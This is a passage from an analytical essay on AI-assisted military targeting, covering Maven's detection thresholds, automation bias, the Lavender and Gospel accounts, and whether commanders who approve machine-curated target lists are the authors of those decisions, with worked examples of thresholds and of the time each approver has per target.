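If the launcher passes, it goes to Maven's Target Workbench, which lists targets in order of priority. A Maven algorithm proposes weapons for a target and ranks them. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Someone with authority approves the attack, and Maven passes the order to the artillery's fire-control system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on a study of the corps' exercises, describes much the same sequence and includes a stage at which users narrow the candidates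 down to lawful targets.

People make decisions at several points, and the commander makes some of them beforehand. An officer who puts the orchard launcher first because launchers head the high-payoff list is following the commander's stated priority, which resembles the guidance a commander gives the staff before it develops courses of action. But the list can only sort detections that the model has already passed. If the trees lower the launcher's score too far, the commander may never hear about it, even with launchers at the top of the list.

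Targeting software has since added language models. Commanders can have the system generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station" or "missile battery" and rank the targets by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Cameras can't measure strategic importance, so the ranking depends on how a person or a model has defined it. A replacement model could rank the same targets differently, and an officer looking at the screen might not notice. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The label obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

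In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department promises testing and oversight, and states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Agents that read through the intelligence and turn part of it into options are selecting in the ordinary sense of the word, though the department's statement may well be accurate if "select" means the final decision to attack. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official who does not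 work on the program warns that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Targeting software filters items mainly by score and rank. It shows an item if its score meets a threshold and it ranks high enough to fit in the available places on the display. The person at the screen doesn't see the rest. A real system may apply this rule several times, with different thresholds and numbers of places.

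An invented example shows how much the selection depends on the threshold *t*. Suppose the sensors produce 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are real targets and 9,800 are tractors, sheds, decoys and shadows. A strict threshold lets through 60 percent of the real targets (120) and 0.5 percent of the rest (49). A looser one lets through 85 percent of the real targets (170) and 3 percent of the rest (294).

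| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets shown | 120 | 170 |
| False targets shown | 49 | 294 |
| All items shown | 169 | 464 |
| Share of shown items that are real | 71% | 37% |
| Real targets left out | 80 | 30 |

Loosening the threshold adds 50 real targets and 245 false ones, or about five false targets for each real one. False candidates outnumber real targets by 49 to one, so even an error rate of 3 percent produces many false targets.

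The choice of setting depends on which mistakes the commander is willing to risk, just as a staff must judge how many casualties to accept for a bridge. If rockets are landing on the brigade and it has enough analysts to check 464 items, the commander might want the looser setting. In a crowded city, where a false target may be a family's van, a careful commander would probably prefer the strict one or insist on much more checking.

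The table doesn't account for the display limit. Suppose the screen or the analysts' time allows for only 100 items. If the software ranks by score, the threshold makes no difference, because the 100 highest scores are the same under both. But if it ranks by apparent military value, and a false launcher looks as valuable as a real one, the 100 items would include about 71 real targets under the strict threshold and only about 37 under the looser one, so an officer who loosened the threshold to avoid missing targets would see fewer real ones.

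In an actual operation, nobody would know that there were 200 real targets. Analysts can count the false detections they reject but not the targets the model missed, so nobody could fill in the last row of the table.

### Who chooses the number

The accounts from CSIS and the U.S. Field Artillery Association do not state who sets Maven's detection threshold or whether commanders know its value. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) could choose a setting when it releases a model. It took over the imagery side of Maven in 2023, and its detection models now feed military workflows, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. A contractor could also supply a default that nobody changes, or an analyst in the unit could adjust the threshold. Probasco found that users can select which algorithms to apply, which gives the unit some influence, but an officer can pick an algorithm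 without knowing how many real targets it tends to miss.

More information may not appear soon. The Pentagon office responsible for Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in 2026, and experts have urged it to publish more about itself, as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Even a commander who knows the threshold may not know what share of real targets it will find on a given day. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, consulted the developers and got it improved. This is good evidence that users can correct a model, but it also suggests that the same threshold might find 85 percent of real targets in clear weather and far fewer in snow.

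The threshold trades missed targets against false ones, so setting it is less like calibrating a gun sight, which commanders don't do, than like choosing the criteria and weights for comparing courses of action, which doctrine does put before the commander. Human staffs have thresholds too. An analyst who decides that a blurry photograph isn't worth reporting is applying one, which may be stricter late at night and which the commander can't look up. Software could be better than a staff in this respect if the commander knows that the threshold exists, because it is a definite value that the commander could ask for, change, and check afterwards.

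### Whole plans and single targets

Public discussion of military AI often fails to distinguish software that writes plans from software that lists targets. COA-GPT, the Army research laboratory's planning testbed, writes plans. According to Jensen, leaders at several levels can direct its AI agents by drawing on a shared map, and soldiers try it in regular experiments so that their feedback can shape it. For the river mission, such software might propose the ford plan and the helicopter plan. Similarly, in a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features that were still planned, an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven itself can now draft potential courses of action.

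Whatever their quality, these machine-generated plans are courses of action in the traditional sense, because they are alternative plans for the whole force. A commander who chooses the ford plan gives up the helicopter plan, at least for now, and the staff can put both through the five screening tests and a wargame.

Unlike courses of action, the items on a target list are not alternatives to each other. Approving a launcher doesn't rule out approving a radar, and a commander can approve forty targets together. The requirement that options be distinguishable doesn't apply either, since forty identical launchers can be forty valid entries. Each target needs its own evidence about what it is, whether an attack would be lawful and who lives nearby. Comparison also helps less than it does with plans. A plan's weaknesses may be easier to see beside a stronger plan, but a farm trailer that the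 model has mislabeled as a launcher is no easier to spot because a real launcher is next to it on the list.

Targeting software's output is easy to confuse with a staff's courses of action because people use the term "course of action" for both. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that Maven had gone from "identifying a target to now coming up with a course of action". He appears to have meant a way to strike that target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the term the same way in an illustrative case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Their imagined system first produces a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system generates "courses of action" that pair aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When the target is about to move, the system offers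 a revised option with a larger blast radius, and the officers weigh the target's escape against the greater danger to people nearby.

Strike options like these are alternatives to one another, so choosing between them resembles a staff's decision briefing on a small scale. But they differ only in how to attack the launcher, and the list doesn't include leaving it alone unless somebody adds that option.

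### Target nomination and the Tuesday lunches

Armies have a much closer human counterpart to the target list in target nomination, the proposal of a specific object or person for attack, with supporting evidence, to those who can approve it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how nomination fits into the 72-hour cycle that produces a day's orders for military aircraft. Staffs spend about 24 of those hours developing, nominating and ranking targets to produce the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List, and a cycle can involve hundreds of targets. Recently, staffs have done most of this work in spreadsheets and slides, which headquarters struggle to keep consistent with one another.

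Planners commonly draw a line across the list to show how many of the targets the available aircraft can probably cover. The line works somewhat like a display limit, but the targets below it stay on the list, so anyone at the meeting can ask why a particular bridge ranked 140th.

The best-known historical example is President Johnson's Tuesday lunches. During Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, Johnson reviewed proposed targets at the White House with a few senior advisers, including Rusk and McNamara, usually over lunch on a Tuesday. The proposals came from a list of 94 targets that the Joint Chiefs had drawn up in 1964 and from the military commands. A sheet on each target gave the expected military benefit, the risk to American aircrews and the likely civilian casualties. The advisers also considered whether a strike might bring China or the Soviet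 Union into the war. Johnson approved some targets, refused others, and held back many near Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border for months or years.

Johnson therefore chose in both ways, between courses of action in November 1964 and target by target at the lunches. The sheets could help him decide whether a particular fuel depot was worth the risk, but they didn't address whether to bomb North Vietnam, because he had already decided that. Someone who approves targets one at a time can consider each one carefully and never reconsider whether the campaign makes sense.

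Johnson's lunches are a mixed precedent. Many officers resented them as civilian meddling in military detail, and for much of the campaign no senior officer attended regularly, so Johnson often could not question the people who had proposed a target. But the Joint Chiefs knew which targets he had refused and kept asking for them, whereas nobody argues for a launcher that the software scored just below the threshold.

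People nominating targets have also made terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had nominated the building believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still had the embassy at its old address. A similar mistake seems to have occurred on the first day of the US air campaign against Iran in 2026, when a strike hit a girls' school and killed at least 175 people, by Breaking Defense's count. According to Defense One (2026), a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a designated target.

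Defense One treats the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting proceed faster than people check it. That may be right, but the reported error began in an outdated record. The building was where the record placed it, so changing the detection threshold would not have corrected the error. To correct it, someone had to find out that the building was now a school.

### Overrated options and missing ones

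Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues that targeting software also creates a different problem, which he calls the "triage trap". In this trap, the software presents a single best target. The alternatives disappear earlier in the process, so the commander never sees them and is left to approve the only option on the screen.

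His example of misjudging visible evidence comes from Iraq in 2003, when crews of Patriot air-defense missiles trusted the system's classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. A case in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) also involves visible items. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

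Talbert illustrates the missing alternative with a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a particular person, who left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system moved the feed from that exit down its ranking and promoted stronger matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage only after data from another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognized him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers the exercise as an illustration, not as proof. It is also a mild case, because the footage still existed and the analyst had a reason to go back to it.

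In the invented example, an officer who approves all 169 items on the screen under the strict threshold will attack 49 false targets. More skepticism would help the officer avoid those attacks, but not find the 80 real targets that never appeared.

Talbert accepts that the pressures behind the trap are older than AI. President Johnson's options in late 1964 also included no serious case for negotiating, but George Ball and others knew it was missing and could have told him.

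Talbert proposes that the person who finds a target should not also authorize the attack. He would also hide the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, and have the decision-maker give a one-sentence reason for the strike. These measures mostly improve decisions about targets already on the screen, and he concedes that they cannot fully prevent the trap. To prevent it, he wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

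The strict threshold excludes 9,831 items, of which 80 are real targets. That is fewer than one in a hundred, so nobody could usefully look through them all. The 295 items between the two thresholds are more promising, because about one in six is real. A commander who asked analysts to check that group separately would recover 50 of the 80 missing targets.

The other 30 launchers are among 9,536 items that score lower still, and some of them may score low because the enemy worked to hide them. Talbert cites open-source reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real equipment. An enemy who has learned what the model looks for will work hardest to hide the equipment it most needs, so the launchers that even a check of near misses fails to find could be the ones the commander most needed to know about.

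## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

People who defend targeting software by pointing to human staffs seldom write the argument out in full. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A commander who chooses among staff-framed courses of action is the author of the decision.
2. Machine-curated targets stand to the commander as those courses of action do, in every respect that matters for authorship.
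3. So a commander who chooses from machine-curated targets is the author of that decision.

"Machine-curated" means software has selected, filtered, ranked and presented the targets before a person sees them. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true and what it takes to be an author.

A decision is the commander's own if the commander understands it, makes it for reasons he or she can state, and could refuse or revise it. Suppose the commander in the river example picks the ford because helicopters would have to fly over enemy air defenses. The commander knows that using the ford delays the brigade by two hours, and would have sent the plan back if the delay had been six. The decision is that commander's own even though a captain drafted the plan. Another commander signs the same plan because the staff recommended it. The order and the legal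 authority behind it are identical, but this commander could not explain the choice, so the decision is hardly the commander's own.

Authorship is different from responsibility. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep. Similarly, according to *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, a state stays responsible for what autonomous weapons do because a commander is ultimately responsible for authorizing their use. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether anyone understood the attack.

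By this standard, premise 1 is too strong. Some commanders are absent from planning and some approve the only plan they are offered, so choosing from what the staff offers isn't enough to make a commander the author. A more accurate premise is that such a commander can be the author if he or she understands the options, has reasons for the choice and is able to refuse. The conclusion then becomes that a commander who chooses from machine-curated targets can be the author if the same conditions hold. Defenders of the software would like an unconditional conclusion, since critics dispute whether the conditions hold, but the argument can't support one because the unconditional premise is false even for staffs.

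### Three conclusions of rising strength

People could use the precedent to support any of three conclusions, each of which needs a closer similarity between software and staffs than the one before:

- Curation alone does not remove authorship.
- Machine curation is no worse than staff framing.
- The safeguards that armies use for staffs are enough for machines.

A single example shows that curation alone does not remove authorship. A commander who chooses thoughtfully between plans that someone else drafted is still the author of the decision, even without having seen every option. This argument does not require the software to resemble a staff.

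Showing that machine curation is no worse than a staff's requires comparing how often commanders understand what each presents to them and how often they can correct it. Staffs sometimes add decoys or leave out good plans, so machine curation may not have to be very good to match them. If so, matching them would not prove much, because two practices can be equally bad.

Even if machine selection is as good as a staff's work, it doesn't follow that the same safeguards will work for both. An airline that found an autopilot as reliable as a human copilot still wouldn't certify it with an interview and a medical examination. Armies check staffs in ways that suit people. The commander gives guidance, asks questions at briefings and remembers which officers were wrong last time. These checks might not catch a detection model's mistakes.

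### Who holds which part

No published work appears to state the whole argument. Different people hold parts of it, often while discussing something else.

Officials' assurances are mostly about the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Israel makes a similar claim about Gospel, its software for finding buildings and other structures to attack, and has likened it to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Even if these assurances are accurate, they establish little about authorship, because the commander who signed at three in the morning also made the final decision.

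Legal writing comes closer to premise 1. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* says that a commander who decides whether to use an autonomous weapon based on certain information is doing what the law of armed conflict already expects. For premise 2, Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* presents targeting as still a command process, in which AI organizes the data and commanders keep authority over which risks are acceptable.

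*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends traditional principles of command to machines. In its example, a commander compares options for an uncrewed ground vehicle by time, exposure to the enemy and the risk of mechanical failure, then leaves the vehicle to manage the chosen one. This closely resembles a staff briefing, but the commander's options are alternative ways to carry out a task, while the items on a target list are not alternatives to one another.

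Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, partly supports the claim about safeguards. Roorda concludes that states may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps similar to those in NATO's targeting doctrine and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. Someone could accept this conclusion about lawfulness and still doubt that the commander is the author of each attack.

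Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They reject as flawed the presumption that software preserves human judgment merely because it shapes the use of force without carrying it out. A defender can correctly reply that staffs also structure the decision, but a commander who gives guidance at the start and approves the mission statement has entered the process well before the staff drafts any options. The objection is therefore strongest when the commander first gets involved once the system's output is on the screen.

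Their recommendations address the claim about safeguards. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to have operators review every target carefully at each stage. They also want readable records of the software's reasoning and mandatory legal reviews. These recommendations imply that ordinary staff checks are not enough. But they also assume that people can keep meaningful control over curated targets, which is compatible with the claim that curation alone does not remove authorship.

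### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes the most developed case for something like premise 2, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that militaries already use doctrine, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict to decide in advance how to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of harming civilians. In his view, AI systems "formalize" this process without replacing it. He doesn't mention staffs or courses of action.

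Santoro's main example is a white van. Soldiers have intelligence linking a white van to a threat, and they see one approaching. The color is almost no help, so they look at the van's route, its timing and whether it is behaving oddly. Santoro disputes the common view that only somebody at the scene can make this judgment. He argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for a decision about life and death.

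He treats novelty the same way. If a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive operational data, he sees no reason to expect one overloaded operator to do better. He concludes that people should settle the balance between the two errors when they design the system. Operators at the front would watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, but their power to override individual decisions would no longer be the main safeguard.

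The dilemma leaves out the soldier who has information the system lacks, perhaps because he bought bread from that van last week. Santoro partly allows for this, since he rejects reliance on an operator who has no more information than the system. But people on the spot sometimes have other information, and the power to override is most useful then.

Santoro also underestimates how much doctrine leaves open. Suppose the rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty" that a target is military. The software needs a numerical threshold and the rules don't give one, so somebody has to decide whether reasonable certainty means a score of 0.8 or 0.95. Officers used to judge this case by case, probably inconsistently, whereas whoever sets the threshold now decides for all of them. This may well be an improvement, but setting the threshold is a new decision, and it is the commander's only if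 the commander chose the number or knowingly approved it.

So control at the design stage could keep people in charge without making the commander the author of the machine's selections. A staff drafts its options after hearing from its commander, whereas a company may have calibrated a model years earlier for users it never met. The two cases are most alike when the software uses the commander's own priorities, as with the high-payoff target list.

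Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make the related objection that a Dutch proposal to locate human control with commanders at the planning stage is too permissive. But they also think attempts to define human control generally fail because they apply one formula to every weapon and every use. A rule that always puts control at the final decision would have the same fault.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University agree with Santoro about timing. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that by the time a strike reaches a person for approval, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to decide. Stopping for approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive, so they would build the commander's intent into it beforehand.

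Their model uses ideas from signal processing to represent the software's behavior as a spectrum *A*(*f*), where *f* is how quickly each kind of behavior changes. Commander's intent and policy limits have low frequencies because they change slowly, while reactions to a new sensor report have high ones. A weighting function *W*(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, and the result, *S*(*f*), is what the system does. If weighting means multiplication, as it usually does in signal processing, then *S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*). A weight of 1 would keep the order to spare the bridge at full strength, and a weight of 0.2 would reduce the software's tendency to jump to newly detected targets to a fifth of its original strength.

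Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure *A*, or how to derive *W* from a commander's paragraph of intent, so their model is still an outline. But their diagnosis is a problem for the official assurances. If a final approval comes too late to count for much, a commander's authorship has to come from an earlier stage, and pointing out that a human approved the strike isn't enough to show it.

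### Control across the targeting process

Santoro, Annett and Giordano all ask when humans should exercise control. Merel Ekelhof asks whether any one person ever had that control. She is a legal researcher who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners and took part in targeting courses and exercises. In *Autonomous weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2018), she describes a routine mission in which a pilot flies an F-16 to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

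Before takeoff the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. The pilot enters the coordinates and flies into range. A computer indicates when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite signals. The pilot typically never sees the target, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. Article 36, a campaign group, has argued that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without awareness of what is happening, is not human control in any substantive sense. The pilot's control over this strike might fail that test, even though no AI is involved.

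Ekelhof concludes that we should examine whether the organization as a whole makes the critical decisions properly, rather than focus on the pilot. Control is distributed among the intelligence officers who developed the target, the lawyers and commanders who reviewed it, and others who chose the weapon.

Distributed control helps the argument from precedent because critics can't fault software for taking away a complete, personal control that nobody had. But it also creates a difficulty for premise 2. If people exercised much of their control while finding and checking targets, then software that takes over those tasks takes over some of that control, even if the commander's part at the end looks the same. Ekelhof recognizes this in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), citing an estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She also argues that technology that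 determines what data people see can be as influential as technology that releases a weapon, and potentially more so. She thinks the result depends on how armies introduce the software, since better information could increase people's control.

Distributed control is also hard to reconcile with authorship. An organization can make a well-controlled decision that no single member fully understands, and the F-16 mission may be an example. But the argument from precedent works only if the commander personally understands the choice and has reasons for it. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* is more cautious than Ekelhof about such distribution, and treats agency distributed between people and machines as a foundational legal and ethical challenge.

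Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock raise a different problem for the claim that machine curation is no worse than staff framing. According to a summary of their work in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they think debates about whether humans or machines perform better are misleading, because using AI creates complex interactions between the two and changes how targeting works. For example, analysts' corrections helped improve Maven's detection model, so the machine and the staff could not be compared as if they were separate.

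They are writing about compliance with the law of war, but the point also applies to authorship. An army could still compare a staff that uses the software with a similar staff that doesn't, to see which commanders can better explain their decisions. But it can't settle the matter by comparing a model's error rate with an analyst's.

### Whether long practice proves anything

Premise 1 gets much of its appeal from history. Armies have let commanders choose from staff options for more than a century, and few people doubt that those commanders were really deciding. But a practice's long history may show only that people tolerated it, as they tolerated surgeons operating with unwashed hands for centuries.

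*Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues the automated features of 28 air defense systems, offers a military example. It argues that the use of these systems led militaries to treat a reduced role for operators as acceptable and "appropriate", a norm that policymakers never explicitly stated. If that is right, somebody could now cite decades of air defense as a precedent for giving operators little to do, even though the practice of those decades is itself in question.

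Defenders of the precedent could reply that armies have had strong reasons to notice bad practices, since they lose battles and soldiers die. This is a fair point about plans that fail visibly, but it is weaker for framing, because a commander who never saw the helicopter plan won't find out that it would have saved two hundred lives. A faulty way of selecting options could therefore last a long time without anyone learning of the harm it did.

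A better reply is that nobody can consider every possible plan, so somebody has to select, and a standard of authorship that ruled out all selection would mean that no commander had ever made a decision. Premise 1 also doesn't need support from history if it rests directly on authorship. The commander who understood the ford plan, had reasons for it and could have refused it was its author, and would have been even if no army had used a staff before. I think this saves the premise in its conditional form, but it has a drawback.

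The century of practice no longer supports the argument, and a defender of targeting software has to show that the commanders using it understand its selections, have reasons for approving them and can refuse them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Software differs from a staff in many ways, which makes premise 2 hard to judge as a whole. Three thought experiments separate some of the differences.

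In the earlier invented example, a strict threshold produced a list of 169 items, 49 of them false. Suppose forty analysts had made that list from photographs, with the same order and omissions. They have gone off shift and left no more notes than the software would, and the commander has just as much time. The only difference is that people did the curating. In both cases, a commander who approves all 169 items in ten minutes is not much of an author, and one who studies each item and can explain each approval is equally the author. The use of a machine does not seem to matter in itself for authorship.

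Some people will still feel that the handmade list is better because a person thought about each target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a view that could support them, that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. Wood and colleagues similarly worry that software that nominates targets lets people offload the choice of who might live or die. These are serious objections, but they mostly concern what armies owe the people they attack. Machine curation could be wrong for that reason even if the commander were fully the author of the decision.

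Now suppose a staff receives the commander's guidance and delivers three well-written courses of action, but answers no questions. The commander can still read the plans, compare them and reject them all, but can't question whoever framed them. If the ford plan depends on the water staying below a meter, the commander can't ask where that figure came from, or why there is no helicopter plan. Annett and Giordano hold in *Losing the Loop* that meaningful involvement requires the ability to interrogate a system's outputs, understand how it reaches decisions and intervene. With the silent staff, the commander can still intervene but loses most of the ability to interrogate the plans and understand how the staff reached them. The commander's authorship is therefore weaker, even though the staff is entirely human.

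A commander who could ask questions but never does ends up knowing as little as one with a silent staff, though only the first can fix the problem by asking.

Finally, imagine a staff of ten thousand analysts, spread across every headquarters in an army, who all make the same errors. Each is as accurate as an ordinary analyst, and mistakes 5 percent of harmless farm trailers for rocket launchers. If their errors were independent, any three analysts would all misjudge the same trailer only 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 8,000 trailers. But these analysts all learned from the same teacher, so all ten thousand are wrong about the same one trailer in 20. Real analysts fall somewhere in between, since they attend the same schools and read the same manuals.

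This isolates the effect of shared error by keeping accuracy constant. Shared error hardly affects whether one commander is the author of one decision, because that commander can still understand the evidence, give reasons and refuse. But it destroys the value of a second opinion from inside the army. The claim that curation alone does not remove authorship still holds, but staff safeguards may not be enough for machines wherever those safeguards depend on someone else seeing the trailer differently.

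The features can also make each other worse. A staff that doesn't explain its work is tolerable if another headquarters can check it, and a shared error is less dangerous if the commander can ask an analyst why the trailer looks like a launcher. Without either remedy, a commander may attack a farm for reasons that seem good to everyone in the headquarters.

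## Scale and speed

Targeting software differs from a staff most visibly in how many targets it handles and how fast it works. Scale and speed can occur separately, though people usually mention them together. Scale is the number of decisions that one set of framing choices affects. Speed concerns the time a decision-maker has between seeing the options and having to choose. President Johnson's advisers worked through a long list of targets over months, so they had some of the scale without the time pressure. A president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way has only minutes to make a single decision.

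### What the throughput figures count

The best-known figure for scale is that about 20 people can now do targeting work that took some 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give this figure, comparing the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 with the invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes a fuller version of the assessment and dates it to the corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024. In that version, a corps cell of roughly 20 people matched the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, although the older cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

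The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war, and it may count only the members of one cell but everyone who supported the other. The corps' 20 also had support from the people who built and maintained their software. The saving in labor is probably large, but a ratio of 100 to one may well overstate it. The ratio also compares only numbers of people, so it doesn't show how many targets anyone approved.

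Figures for the number of targets come mainly from the journalist Katrina Manson. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand. Language models then raised it to 5,000, according to *Omniscience, Omnipresence, and Omnipotence* (Manson, 2026), a book excerpt in WIRED. GZERO Media describes the same increase, but in the number of targets the system could "process". Under either description, 5,000 is a claimed daily capacity, not a count of targets that officers approved or aircraft struck.

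The number of targets struck is much lower. US Central Command reported 1,000 on the opening day of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. That averages about 300 a day over roughly six weeks, or 6 percent of the claimed capacity. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's strikes were not necessarily because of AI. Staffs often prepare the opening targets of an air campaign long before it starts.

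### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed claims about hurried review concern Israel's use of Gospel and a second system, Lavender, in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Lavender reportedly rates people instead of buildings. The main source on it is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) in +972 Magazine, which draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

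According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the officers' account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they had. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said that the military knew the system was only about 90 percent accurate, and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day.

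*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) repeats an estimate that the output of target generation as a whole rose "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". This figure counts targets that the software offered for review, and the 37,000 counts people on a list, so neither is a number of approved attacks.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom the military could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm.

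The two accounts conflict directly over what Lavender is, but much less over review times. The IDF's reply sets out what analysts have to do, and the officers described how quickly they did it. An army could require analysts to examine every target individually, and they could still spend only 20 seconds on each.

Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check the remaining claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. RUSI still thinks the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which presents the opposing accounts, notes that the IDF also rejects "outright" the charge that its tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. That charge concerns policy,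 so the officers' review times could be accurate even if it is false.

### How long an approver has

The average time available for each target is the number of approvers times the hours each works in a day, divided by the number of targets that day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one approver working 24 hours a day would have 86 seconds per target at 1,000 targets a day and 17 seconds at 5,000. Ten approvers on twelve-hour shifts would have 86 seconds per target at 5,000 a day.

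| Targets a day | One approver, 24 hours | Ten approvers, 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 86 seconds |

A commander who spends an hour at a briefing on three courses of action has 20 minutes for each, about 14 times as long as 86 seconds and about 70 times as long as 17 seconds. The commander also usually already knows the problem, having approved the mission statement and perhaps seen sketches of the options, while someone approving targets may be seeing each one for the first time.

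The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, since approving a strike on a launcher in an empty orchard involves far fewer questions than approving a brigade's plan. The approver's 86 seconds may also come after analysts have spent hours on the target. Commanders who know and trust that work don't have to repeat it, just as they don't recalculate the staff's fuel estimate.

It therefore matters a great deal how much earlier human work the person approving a strike can rely on. Manson told Hendrix that the people building Maven identified six points in the decision cycle where people took part. With Maven, computers replace them at three of those points, and a person becomes a supervisor at one. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, and a person still makes the final decision to strike. But if software has taken over earlier checks, that person needs more time to make the decision,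 and the same software makes it possible to give them less.

An army could hire more approvers. Reviewing 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 70 people working a twelve-hour shift, and reviewing them for an hour each would take about 417. A cell of 20 could not do that much review, so a headquarters that wanted it would have to add back some of the labor that the software saved.

At lower volumes, approvers need not hurry. Ten approvers could have spent an average of 24 minutes on each target struck in Iran, although only just over seven minutes on each target on the opening day. Manson notes that judging whether the vetting was adequate would require the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

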